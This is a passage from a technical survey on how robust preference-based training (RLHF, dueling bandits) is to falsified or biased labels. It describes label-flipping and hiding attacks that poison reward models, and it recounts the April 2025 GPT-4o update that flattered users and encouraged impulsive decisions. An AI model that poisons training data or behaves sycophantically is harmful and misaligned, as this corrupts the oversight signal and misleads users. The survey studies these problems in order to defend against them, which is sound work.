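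Even a learner that knows ρ can provably suffer regret of order d·max(√T, T^ρ). This has the same form as the penalty for a strong adversary, with T^ρ in place of C. Suppose d = 20, ρ = 3/4 and the error in round t is 0.75/t^(1/4). Over a million rounds, the errors add up to about 31,600. By the last round, the error has fallen to 0.024, which changes a Bradley–Terry probability by at most 0.6 percentage points. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is still about 632,000, compared with 20,000 for honest feedback.

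The proof shows why small errors can cause so much regret. Each feature has a weight of either β or −β, and the learner must find out which. The rater's error exactly cancels the contribution of one feature, so the feedback is the same whether that weight is positive or negative. Cheng and colleagues first show this for numerical rewards and then convert the result to comparisons with a linear link function. If β is small, the cancelled contribution is small too, so an error that shrinks over time can still cancel it. A rater who overlooks slight differences in one feature would produce the same feedback without intending to mislead.

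The result does not apply directly to RCDB, because it was proved for a reward that is not linear. That reward rises to a single peak and curves downwards on every side, and the learner can choose any point in a continuous region. Cheng and colleagues therefore say only that their result "hints" that imperfect feedback is as hard to learn from as falsified feedback. They also give an algorithm for their own setting that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when ρ is known. It moves its choices step by step in the direction the comparisons favour, without estimating reward weights for a known set of features.

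## Multi-step tasks and fixed datasets

In the results so far, each round ends when a rater compares two answers, and those answers don't affect the next prompt. A robot, or a model holding a long conversation, takes many steps before anyone judges the result. The rater then compares whole trajectories, each a full record of the states and actions in one attempt at the task. One label covers all the steps, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards.

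With linear rewards, the estimation barely changes, because the steps' features add up to one feature vector for the trajectory and RCDB's weighted fit still works. The loss is harder to control, because the learner chooses only its actions and the trajectory that follows depends partly on chance.

### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

Ni and Lai extend uncertainty weighting to this setting. Each episode counts as one round. The learner runs its policy once, and a rater compares the resulting trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. A strong adversary may flip up to C of the rater's labels.

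The quality of a policy is the average reward of its worst α fraction of trajectories, a measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). If a policy earns 0 in 10% of attempts, 0.5 in another 10% and 1 in the rest, its average reward is 0.85, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is only 0.25. Regret adds up how far each episode's policy falls short of the best achievable CVaR. When the learner knows how its actions affect the next state, the regret is of order

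(d/κ)·√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ is again the smallest slope of the link function. (Here α is a fraction of outcomes and has nothing to do with the weighting threshold.) With α = 1, the measure is the ordinary average and the bound has the same form as RCDB's. With α = 0.1, the clean term is 3.2 times as large and the corruption term ten times. In the running example, with d = 20, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the two terms are 63,000 and 200,000 before dividing by κ. If trajectories differ from the reference by at most 1 in reward, 1/κ is 5.1 on the logistic curve and the total is about 1.3 million, while the largest possible regret is 2 million.

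The two terms depend on α differently because only the worst outcomes matter, and the learner sees about αT of them. Averaging n honest labels leaves an error of order 1/√n, and C false labels can shift the average by C/n. With n = αT, the first error is 1/√(αT) per round, which adds up to √(T/α) over T rounds. The second is C/(αT) per round, which adds up to C/α.

The proof by Ni and Lai makes this precise by giving each trajectory an importance q, which is 1/α for the worst α fraction of trajectories and zero for the others, so it averages 1. The loss in an episode is at most the average over trajectories of q times the uncertainty about the trajectory's reward. For comparisons with full weight, the proof uses both the average of q and its maximum, which gives √(T/α) instead of the √T/α that the maximum alone would give. For comparisons with reduced weight, the total uncertainty hardly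 depends on T, but it may all fall on the worst outcomes, so the proof multiplies it by the full 1/α.

Ni and Lai prove only an upper bound, but the hiding attack suggests that its factor of 1/α is real. Suppose every option leads to a bad outcome in 10% of episodes, and the best option's bad outcome is better than the others' by Δ = 0.2. The best option's CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.2 higher than the others'. The adversary needs to falsify labels only when the bad outcome occurs. If the reference is of similar quality to the bad outcome, 5 flips per 100 such comparisons are enough, so 1,000 flips last for 20,000 bad outcomes, or 200,000 episodes. Testing one of the other options for that long adds 40,000 to the regret, which equals C/(κα) with κ = 1/4.

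A developer might want to use CVaR to protect rare kinds of prompt, which barely affect the average. In an earlier example, 1,000 flips made the reward model wrong about a kind of prompt that occurred in 0.2% of comparisons. CVaR at α = 0.002 would reveal such a failure, but the corruption term would then be 500 times as large. In the running example, it would be 10 million even before dividing by κ, so the bound would guarantee nothing about such rare prompts.

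The number of steps H doesn't appear in the bound because Ni and Lai normalise the reward of the whole trajectory. If each of ten steps could contribute as much as 1 to the difference from the reference, the total could reach 10, and 1/κ would be about 22,000. A longer task can also need more features. A reward with a separate value for every combination of step, state and action has d = HSA features, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With five steps, ten states and four actions, d is 200.

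If the learner must also learn how its actions change the state, the regret grows by a term of order (H/α)(SA + S√(AT)). This term doesn't contain C, because the adversary can falsify labels but not the observed state changes.

### Lower regret from an invalid confidence set

Ni and Lai tested their method on a two-step task with nine possible plans, four outcomes and two reward features. They set α = 0.2, ran 6,000 episodes and allowed 20 flips. Under four attacks modelled on those of Di and colleagues, the average final regret over ten trials was between 2,603 and 2,700 with uncertainty weighting and between 5,367 and 5,505 without it. When the learner also had to estimate the effects of its actions, the figures were 3,559 to 3,630 with weighting and 5,943 to 6,026 without. The weighted learner had lower regret in every trial.

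The unweighted learner in this comparison gives every label full weight, but it is also protected against false labels because its confidence radius is widened enough to cover all 20 flips. The experiment therefore shows that weighting protects against false labels with less regret, which agrees with the theory.

A third learner did not account for corruption. Ni and Lai report its results under only one of the four attacks, with varying numbers of flips. Its regret was sometimes lower than that of the protected learners, because its narrower confidence set led it to explore less. But the set became unreliable as flips increased. With known transitions, it contained the true reward throughout the run in eight of ten trials with 60 flips and in none with 80. The two protected learners' sets contained it in every trial.

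Ignoring the false labels could therefore be the better policy under that attack if regret is the only measure. A learner with an invalid confidence set can do well if the attack happens not to exploit its mistake, but it has no guarantee against an attack that does. The set is also misleading about the reward model, and a developer who used it to decide which scores to trust would be too confident in them.

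### Asking the same question many times

Ni and Lai allow one label per episode. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), raters instead compare the same trajectory with a reference m times. The learner averages their answers and uses the link function to convert the average into a reward. It asks the raters only when the reward functions that still fit its data disagree about the trajectory.

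The budget C in this method applies to each trajectory separately, so the adversary may flip at most C of a trajectory's m labels. The adversary therefore cannot concentrate a large total budget on one rare case, but the total number of flips may grow with the number of trajectories.

Suppose the slope of the link function is 0.2 and the learner wants to know a reward to within 0.05. The average label must then be accurate to within 0.01. With honest noise alone, reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 comparisons. C flips among m comparisons shift the average by C/m, so m must also be at least 100C. Up to 25 flips per trajectory, the learner needs no more comparisons than it would for honest noise. Beyond 25, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to C. Yang and colleagues prove the same pattern for the total number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal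 policy.

Their algorithm also raises each average towards 1 by a fraction C/(C + m) of the remaining distance. With m = 10,000 and C = 100, an average of 0.400 becomes 0.406. Low averages rise the most, which encourages the learner to explore trajectories that the adversary may have made look bad. The order of the averages stays the same. As with CW-OFUL, the learner has to know C.

In a simulation on an 11 × 11 grid, the protected learner chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million attempts under attack, the same percentage as an ordinary learner without an attack. This is weak evidence for the defence, because the attack was tiny. With the parameters that Yang and colleagues report, their formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons per trajectory and 5 million flips. One flip in 1.6 million labels shifts the average by less than 0.000001.

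No developer could buy that many labels, but far fewer repetitions can help if the labels come from separate people. A single flip reverses all the evidence about a pair that has only one label, but if five different vendors each label the pair, one dishonest vendor can reverse only one of the five labels. The repeated labels cost money that could have bought comparisons of new answers.

### When every preference may be adversarial

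A budget assumes that most labels are honest. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, drop this assumption and let preferences change arbitrarily between episodes. The learner shows a pair of options at each step, as a recommendation page might, and the pair can affect what the user sees next. The adversary fixes all the preference probabilities before the first episode, so it cannot react to the learner's choices.

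There is no true reward in this problem. An option's quality in a given state is its Borda score, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is of order

(H³SK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors and a maximum of HT, where K is the number of options. With five steps, ten states, 20 options and a million episodes, this is about 292,000 out of a possible 5 million.

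Regret grows as T^(2/3) because the learner must keep comparing random pairs to estimate the scores, and many of those pairs contain poor options. In a multi-step task, such a comparison can also take the learner to a worse state for the rest of the episode. Tsuchiya and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret by H^(1/3), where H is the number of steps, or by about 1.7 for five steps.

With a budget of C = T, the bound dC exceeds the largest possible regret, yet here the average regret goes to zero even though the adversary controls every preference. The results differ because Tsuchiya and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed policy according to the preferences that the adversary chose. A learner that adopts a dishonest vendor's preferences can have low regret by this standard. The result is useful when preferences are real but inconsistent, but it offers no protection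 against falsified ones.

### Why more data does not remove a false fraction

With a fixed dataset, there are no later rounds in which to lose reward or correct a mistake, so guarantees for offline RLHF concern the policy at the end. The suboptimality of a policy π is

J(π*) − J(π),

where J is the expected true reward on a random prompt and π* is a target policy, such as the best one available.

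Suppose an adversary falsifies a fraction ε of the comparisons. As the dataset grows, the random noise in the honest labels averages out, but the number of false labels grows in proportion. If one answer is better than another by 1, honest raters prefer it 73.1% of the time. An adversary who reverses 1% of all the labels, choosing only labels that favor the better answer, lowers this to 72.1%. As the developer buys more labels, the estimated difference then approaches 0.95 instead of 1. Honest raters would produce the same data if the true difference were 0.95, so no method can distinguish the two cases using the labels alone.

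Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give most of their bounds in the form g(ε) + c/√N, where ε is the fraction of corrupted comparisons and N is the total number of comparisons. As N grows, only the second term goes to zero, so g(ε) remains as an error floor. This floor persists because ε is held constant. If an adversary could flip only 1,000 labels in total, ε would shrink as the dataset grew, and the floor would shrink with it.

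### What the dataset has to cover

The size of the floor depends on coverage, which describes how well the pairs in the dataset reveal the rewards that matter for the policy. Under uniform coverage, the average squared difference between the features of the two answers in a pair is at least ξ in every direction of feature space. If feature differences have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) proves a lower bound of order ε/(κξ) for a linear reward with false labels under uniform coverage. Even with the best possible ξ, which is 1/d, the bound is of order dε/κ. With d = 20 and ε = 0.001, dε is 0.02, the same as the corruption part dC/T of the average loss in the linear bandit. The online penalty therefore has a close offline counterpart if the dataset covers every direction about equally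 well.

Real datasets rarely cover every direction. A weaker condition requires only that the dataset cover the directions the target policy uses. Specifically, the relative condition number must be finite. This is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the average squared difference between the target policy and a reference policy to the average squared difference between pairs in the dataset. Under this condition, the floor is of order √ε, with further factors for the dimension, κ and the condition number. In the example, √ε is 0.032 and √(dε) is 0.14.

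The square root reflects attacks on directions that the data barely cover. Suppose one feature is the share of an answer devoted to safety warnings. In 1,000 of a million comparisons, one answer consists entirely of warnings and the other has none, and the remaining pairs don't differ in this feature. The target policy devotes 3% of every answer to warnings, and the true weight of the feature is 1. An adversary with ε = 0.001 can flip enough of these labels to reverse the sign of the estimated weight. The trained policy then leaves out all warnings and loses 0.03 in reward on every prompt, or about √ε. Yet the relative condition number is only 0.03²/0.001 = 0.9, which suggests good coverage.

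The table compares the guarantees. The last column leaves out the number of steps, the dimension, κ and the coverage constants, so it shows only the effect of the fraction.

| Result | Coverage condition | Floor as a function of ε | Value at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | uniform | ε | 0.001 |
| Mandal and colleagues | uniform | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.014 |
| Zhou and colleagues | relative condition number | √ε | 0.032 |
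| Mandal and colleagues | generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.032 |
| Mandal and colleagues | relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.18 |

Mandal and colleagues solve a harder problem than Zhou and colleagues. They allow multi-step tasks, and the adversary may alter the recorded trajectories as well as the labels. For example, a vendor might replace an answer after the rater has judged it. Mandal and colleagues' method first fits the reward while leaving out the ε fraction of comparisons with the lowest probability under the current fit, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. Unlike uncertainty weighting, this step depends on the labels, so it can also discard honest labels that are unlikely under the fit.

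The rate of ε^(1/4) comes from the next step, which searches for the least favourable reward still consistent with the data. When the algorithm can obtain only a policy's estimated value, it must estimate the search direction from small changes in that value, which turns an error of √ε in the value into an error of ε^(1/4) in the result. With a subroutine that also returns the direction, the rate improves to √ε. The improved rate requires a bounded generalised coverage ratio, a condition that penalises thinly covered directions more heavily.

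Zhou and colleagues also found a mistake in the uniform-coverage proof of Mandal and colleagues, whose bound should have contained a factor of 1/κ. The July 2026 version of that theorem has a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the trajectory features, although the headline rate omits it. The flat part of the link function therefore makes false labels more harmful offline as well. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that ε/ξ is the best possible rate under uniform coverage.

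In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend these guarantees to several agents, each with its own preferences. They measure how much the agents could gain in total if each changed its policy while the others kept theirs. With uniform coverage, the floor is again almost proportional to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent could depart from it, the floor is of order √ε. Both floors grow in proportion to the number of agents.

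### Caution without later feedback

An online learner tries uncertain options because new labels will show whether they are good. An offline learner gets no new labels, so the methods above choose the policy with the best worst-case reward across the reward functions that fit the data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) likewise uses pessimism for offline data and optimism for online data. It aims to handle both false labels and overoptimisation, in which a policy earns high reward-model scores for low-quality answers. Pessimism counters overoptimisation by penalising answers unlike those in the dataset.

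Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in its standard form it has no such penalty. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, DPO therefore needs data that cover every policy it might produce, while pessimistic RLHF needs data that cover only the target policy. The floor is of order √ε in both cases, but the coverage factor is often much larger for DPO.

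Privacy protection can make false labels more harmful too. If a system reverses each label with probability 25% so that nobody can be sure what a rater chose, the average difference between labels for the two answers halves, and the learner doubles it during fitting to compensate. When the adversary acts before the random reversals, they also halve the effect of the false labels, and the doubling only restores it. But the doubling amplifies the effect of labels falsified after the reversals, and the floor in the bounds of Zhou and colleagues is then twice as high.

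### Equal regret, different final policies

Suppose two learners each go through a million comparisons in 50 batches of 20,000. One learner is misled in the first five batches, where it loses 0.2 on each of the two answers it shows in each comparison, and makes no mistakes after that. The other makes no mistakes until the last five batches, where it also loses 0.2 on each answer. Both have a regret of 100,000 × 0.4 = 40,000.

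If the developer releases the final policies and each answers 10 million prompts, the first loses nothing and the second loses 2 million. The second pattern could arise if a new kind of prompt appeared late in training and the adversary had saved its flips for those prompts. A regret bound can't distinguish the two runs, because regret adds up the losses regardless of when they occur.

The earlier conversion from regret to final quality avoids this by drawing a policy at random from the whole run. In both runs, a policy drawn this way has an expected loss of 0.02 per answer. But developers usually release the last policy or the one that scores best, and false labels may have distorted the scores. If developers keep earlier policies, about 400 comparisons by trusted raters would typically be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 between the last policy and an earlier one at two standard errors.

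A learner can also have high regret during training and still end with a good policy. If it shows random answers throughout, it may lose 0.5 in reward on each one and still collect data with excellent coverage. Yang and colleagues' guarantee, for example, bounds the number of comparisons and the error of the final policy, but not the reward lost during training.

The suboptimality of the final policy matters more than regret when developers train a model in a few large batches and then release it, because paid raters see the answers during training and users see those of the released model, usually in far greater numbers. Regret is the better measure for a system that keeps learning from its users while it serves them. Neither measure is very informative about users whose prompts differ from those in training.

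The policy stays the same within each batch, so a batch is much like a fixed dataset whose coverage depends on that policy. Besides limiting each vendor's share, the developer can lower the floor by collecting comparisons in directions that the data barely cover. In the safety-warning example, another 10,000 comparisons of answers that differ in this feature would bring their total to 11,000. At the same false fraction, the adversary would have 1,010 flips. Even if it used them all on these comparisons, the estimated weight would be about 0.57 instead of 1, and the trained policy would keep the warnings.

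## When honest errors do not average out

Honest raters can exhaust a corruption budget without any adversary. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time instead of 50%. No single label looks wrong, but if every comparison carries this shift of 0.02 in preference probability, the total over a million labels is 20,000. That is 20 times the √T = 1,000 false labels a learner can tolerate without a higher order of regret.

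The earlier bounds have no separate term for such a shift, because they assume that honest errors cancel over time.

### What the proofs assume about honest errors

Simple treatments of bandits assume that the errors in different rounds are independent. The proofs need less than that. Let η_t be the honest error in round t, which is the honest label minus its expected value under the true reward. He and colleagues require that for every number s,

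E[exp(s·η_t) | past] ≤ exp(s²R²/2),

where the past includes the current choice of option. This is the condition from the linear bandit proof, that an error averages zero given the past and is rarely extreme. Preference labels always meet the second part, with R = 1/2, so for them the whole assumption comes down to the average.

Errors may still depend on one another in other ways. If a few lucky labels for poems lead the learner to show more poems, and labels for poems are noisier than labels for prose, then earlier errors affect the size of later ones. This does no harm as long as nobody could predict the direction of the next error from the past.

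### The step that needs an average of zero

The proof in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* works like an argument about gambling. Take R = 1, and imagine a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that errors will build up in some direction v of feature space. If the learner chooses an option with features x_t, the round multiplies the fortune by

exp(η_t·z − z²/2), where z = v·x_t.

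Under the condition on honest errors, this factor averages at most 1 given the past. The gambler therefore never has a favourable bet, and the average fortune stays at or below 1. The probability that the fortune ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%.

After t rounds, the fortune equals exp(v·S_t − ½Σ(v·x_i)²), where S_t = Ση_i x_i is the accumulated error. It can be large only if S_t is large relative to how much the learner has explored direction v. Since nobody knows the worst direction in advance, the proof spreads the initial fortune over all directions according to a normal distribution. The result, for general R, is the self-normalised bound

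S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t ≤ 2R² log(√(det V_t / det V_0) / δ),

which holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. V_t is the design matrix, which records exploration, and V_0 is its starting value. The right-hand side is of order d log T, and its square root gives the confidence radius of order √d.

If raters lean towards longer answers, the gambler can bet on length and win on average, so the fortune grows exponentially and the bound fails. In the example, suppose the learner uses comparisons of equally good answers to estimate how often the longer one wins. With a 1% chance of failure, its margin of error after n labels is about 0.5·√((log n + 9.2)/n). The margin falls below the true error of 0.02 after about 12,000 labels. After a million labels, the margin is 0.0024, about an eighth of the error, so the learner has high confidence in a wrong value.

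### Tastes, guidelines and moods

Raters' personal tastes do not necessarily violate the condition. Suppose half of all raters like bullet points and half dislike them, which shifts their choices by 0.1 in opposite directions. If each label comes from a new rater drawn at random, past labels don't help predict the next rater's taste, and the average error is zero. But when one user supplies 1,000 labels in a row, the early ones are evidence of that user's taste, so the later errors become predictable.

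Errors from a shared guideline are worse because they push all raters in the same direction. If the instructions reward thoroughness and raters take length as a sign of it, hiring more raters doesn't average out the error. AI judges that share a preference cause the same problem. Earlier outputs can also influence raters. Someone who has just read ten long answers may find a medium-length one refreshingly short. In online RLHF, those outputs come from the learner's policy, so the policy affects the errors in its own training data.

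Some of these influences, such as mood, fade over time. In *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025) allow errors to be predictable from recent rounds if they are less predictable from older ones. Given everything up to m rounds ago, the expected value of the next error is within φ_m of zero, and φ_m shrinks as m grows. Their algorithm ignores the latest m rounds of feedback when choosing each option, so the mood that affected an observation has mostly passed by the time the algorithm uses it.

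For numerical rewards, if φ_m shrinks exponentially over a typical span of τ rounds, the regret bound is of order τd√T, up to logarithms. In the running example with d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, a mood that lasts about 10 rounds raises the bound from 20,000 to 200,000. One that lasts 100 rounds raises it to 2 million, the largest possible regret if rewards lie between −1 and 1. If φ_m shrinks no faster than 1/m, the bound is trivial for runs of any length.

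Errors caused by a labeler's lasting taste don't shrink with more rounds. After t rounds, the squared confidence radius contains the term 2tφ_m(B + 1), where B bounds the length of the reward weights. With B = 1 and φ_m constant at 0.02, this term reaches 80,000 after a million rounds, and the radius grows from about 4.5 to at least 283. The regret bound then grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds.

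The method also requires an upper limit on φ_m, which a developer would have to obtain separately. The options must not depend on earlier feedback either, a requirement that fails if the current policy generates the answers that raters compare.

### How many independent labels a group is worth

If n errors have equal variance and every two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single error. The n labels are therefore worth only

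n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size, and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

Suppose users have lasting tastes that typically shift their probability of choosing an answer by 0.11. For evenly matched answers, this makes the correlation between two labels from the same user about 0.05. A user who supplies 1,000 labels then contributes the equivalent of 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05) = 19.6 independent labels. A million labels are equivalent to about 19,600 independent ones if they come from 1,000 such users, but only about 1,000 if they come from 50 users. Limiting the number of labels per person protects against dishonest annotators and also makes a given number of honest labels more informative.

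Correlation across the whole pool reduces precision far more. If a guideline shifts all labels together by a typical amount of 0.02, the correlation between any two labels is only 0.0016, but the standard error of their average cannot fall below 0.02. A million such labels therefore give about as precise an average as 625 independent ones.

Measured correlations between AI judges are much higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairwise preferences with known answers. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.44, so the nine votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.3 independent votes. The majority vote was right in 92.7% of cases, and the best single judge in 95.5%.

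On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the judges were wrong in 9.1% of the cases in which all nine agreed. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including some that used the correct answers to set the weights, closed at most 11% of the gap, excluding Kohli's one unstable method.

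Choosing judges from different developers helps little. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were on Kohli's panel, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of automated judge, and switching to each vendor's higher-tier model did not remove them. Possible causes include overly literal reading, shared training and a reluctance to give top marks, but the data were not enough to distinguish between them.

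Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence tasks carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. This suggests that human errors are more varied than those of AI judges. But Kohli drew the ten labels from the pooled answers of 100 annotators, without tracking who gave which answer. The estimate therefore reflects how often people find the same items difficult, but not any lasting preferences of individual annotators.

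### Counting bias as corruption

The corruption bounds arguably cover bias already, because they allow false feedback to follow any pattern. A developer can therefore treat the lean towards long answers as the work of an adversary who flips 4% of the votes for the shorter of two equally good answers, which takes about 20,000 flips over a million rounds.

This reply is correct, but the budget then grows in proportion to T. He and colleagues point out that if the feedback is off by at most ε in every round, then C = Tε and the regret is of order

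d√T + dTε.

With ε = 0.02, the second term is 400,000 in the running example, or 0.4 per round. As with any constant share of false labels, a longer run doesn't reduce this average.

With comparison feedback and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound for RCDB, the algorithm with uncertainty weighting, is 9.5 times as large. It is about 4.0 million, which is also the largest possible regret.

The bias does much less damage than the corruption bound allows. On the Bradley–Terry curve, a 52% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.08. If the raters' bias adds at most 0.08 to the reward of the longer answer, a policy that fully adopts it loses at most 0.08 per answer, or 160,000 over a million rounds with two answers each. The corruption bound is larger because it has to cover an adversary who puts 20,000 flips where they do the most damage. However, buying more labels does not remove the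 loss of up to 0.08 per answer.

### What several imperfect sources can achieve

Shi and colleagues study how much it helps to have several sources judge each comparison. In every round, the learner runs its policy and a fixed reference policy once each, and M sources each say which result they prefer. A source may be an annotator, an expert or another reward model. Each source's preference probabilities can differ from an ideal rater's by at most ω in total. Regret is the total amount by which the learner's policies fall short of the best achievable chance of beating the reference, as judged by the ideal rater.

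If the learner knows how its actions change the state, the regret is of order

d√(T/M) + dω.

The algorithm averages the M labels for each comparison and fits a reward model to the averages, using uncertainty weighting. If the sources' random errors are independent, averaging reduces their scale from 1/2 to 1/(2√M). Averaging does not reduce the limit on bias, because if each source deviates by at most ω in total, their average can still deviate by up to ω.

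With d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, the first term falls from 20,000 at M = 1 to 10,000 at M = 4 and 4,000 at M = 25. The second term does not depend on M. It is 20,000 for ω = 1,000 and 400,000 for the lean towards long answers. The second term is larger than the first when ω exceeds √(T/M), which is 1,000 for one source and 200 for 25. A developer who adds sources therefore needs less biased raters to get the full benefit.

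The extra labels also cost money. The average loss from random errors is d/√(MT), so it depends only on the total number of labels, MT. Four opinions on each of 250,000 pairs give the same average loss as one opinion on each of a million pairs.

If the learner must also learn how its actions change the state, the regret has another term that does not shrink as M grows, because more opinions about the same attempt give no new information about the environment. For a task of five steps and a transition model with 20 features, this term is about 447,000, so extra sources would barely reduce the total regret.

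### Why the bias term is unavoidable

Shi and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order max{√(T/M), ω} on some problem. The proof for ω does not involve an attacker. It uses two options, and an ideal rater would prefer the better one to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and the other with probability 1/2. All sources fail to notice the difference and answer at random. Their answers have the same distribution whichever option is better, so the learner picks the wrong one half the time on average.

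With Δ = 0.02 and a million rounds, each source deviates by at most 20,000 in total, and the expected regret is 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000. Adding a thousand sources with the same systematic error would not change the expected regret.

The upper and lower bounds match in T, M and ω but not in the number of features, d. The bias term is ω in the lower bound and dω in the upper bound. The true rate is probably closer to the upper bound when deviations can depend on what the learner shows, because the hiding argument for linear bandits then applies to each of d options in turn.

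Shi and colleagues also argue that simply pooling the labels can be far worse. Their example is a learner that weights all labels equally and sets its confidence radius for random noise alone. They state that its regret can reach order min{ω√T, T}. For ω = 100 and T = 1,000,000, this is 100,000, compared with 1,100 for √T + ω (both without the factor d). Every source in the example has the same bias in every round, so averaging reduces the random noise but not the bias.

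The last step of this argument is weaker than the rest. Shi and colleagues take the rate ω√T from earlier work on linear bandits, including that of He and colleagues, who show only that the usual analysis cannot rule out a loss of this size. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack that supports the general conclusion, because it misleads unprotected linear algorithms in almost every round with very little corruption. A consistent bias towards long answers need not do this much damage. If it acts like a small change in the reward weights, a learner that pools all labels loses little more than the 0.08 per answer calculated above.

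### Sources that err together

Shi and colleagues allow the M sources to have similar biases but assume that, for a given pair, the sources' remaining random errors are independent. The gain from using M sources depends on this assumption, which real sources may not meet.

Suppose nine annotators discuss each pair before they vote, and their random errors have a correlation of 0.44, the figure Kohli measured for AI judges. Their nine labels then carry about as much information as two independent labels. If the discussions about different pairs are unrelated, the errors still average out over the rounds, but the first term of the regret bound falls only from 20,000 to about 14,200. With nine independent annotators, it would fall to 6,700. The learner's confidence radius also has to account for the correlation. If it is set for nine independent sources, the part that covers random errors is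 less than half as wide as it should be.

AI judges can satisfy the independence assumption and still leave the learner without a useful guarantee. Kohli ran the judges in the main tests at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from their answers. If a judge always gives the same label for the same pair, it has no random error that could be correlated with another judge's, so all its errors count as bias. Even a judge that always picks the better answer uses up the corruption budget. If the answers differ by 1 in reward, an ideal rater prefers the better one 73.1% of the time and this judge does so 100% of the time, a deviation of 0.269 in every round. Over a million rounds, ω is 269,000, although the judge's labels are more useful than those of an honest rater. A large ω therefore makes the bound useless without proving that the source is bad.

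### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

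OpenAI mentions no attack. Users presumably reported honestly whether they liked an answer, and their ratings were wrong only as a measure of what the company wanted the model to do. Since many users shared the preference, ratings from more of them would have reinforced it in the reward model. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. If users would have judged the same answers differently after a few weeks, no number of immediate ratings could have corrected the error.

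The checks before release partly shared this error. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and use of the model suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The testers' judgement had a different bias, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to it.

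OpenAI gives no figures for how strongly users favoured agreeable answers or how much weight their ratings had, so the case shows how such a bias can reach a released model but not how large it was. Measuring its size would have taken fairly little data. If a developer writes pairs of answers that are equally good except that one is more agreeable, about 2,500 comparisons by different users are enough to detect a shift of 0.02 at two standard errors. But the developer has to suspect the bias first, and someone other than the users has to decide which answers are equally good. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its tests before deployment measured sycophancy.

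## When the reward is not linear in known features

The guarantee for RCDB, the dueling-bandit algorithm with uncertainty weighting, requires well-behaved noise. Di and colleagues also assume that a fixed function, known in advance, maps each prompt and answer to features, that the true reward is linear in those features, that the learner knows the link function, and that a single reward explains all preferences. Linearity is their version of realizability, the assumption that the learner's model class contains the true reward exactly.

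A neural reward model learns its features during training, so it can represent rewards that are not linear in features chosen beforehand. It usually still uses the Bradley–Terry link and a single reward for all raters, even when these don't match how the raters choose.

### Features that false labels can change

In CW-OFUL and RCDB, the uncertainty u depends only on features, not on labels, so an adversary can distort the estimated reward but cannot directly change the weight of a comparison or the margin of error around a known pair. This separation doesn't hold for a reward model trained end to end, because training on the labels adjusts its features as well as its scores.

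*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) analyses a learner that retrains its whole network on all the labels so far after each comparison. The learner uses the last hidden layer's output as features and builds its design matrix from the differences between the two answers' features. The analysis assumes that no labels are falsified. If an adversary falsified some, they would affect the learned features and therefore the matrix that is supposed to limit their influence.

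Suppose the last hidden layer has two outputs, one that responds to length and one to verse. The design matrix is diag(100, 2) and the weighting threshold α is 0.2, as in an earlier example. A poem and a prose answer of equal length differ by 1 in the verse output, so u = 0.71 and the comparison gets a weight of 0.28. With a tolerance of seven flips and ignoring κ, the confidence radius is 2.8 and the margin is 2.0.

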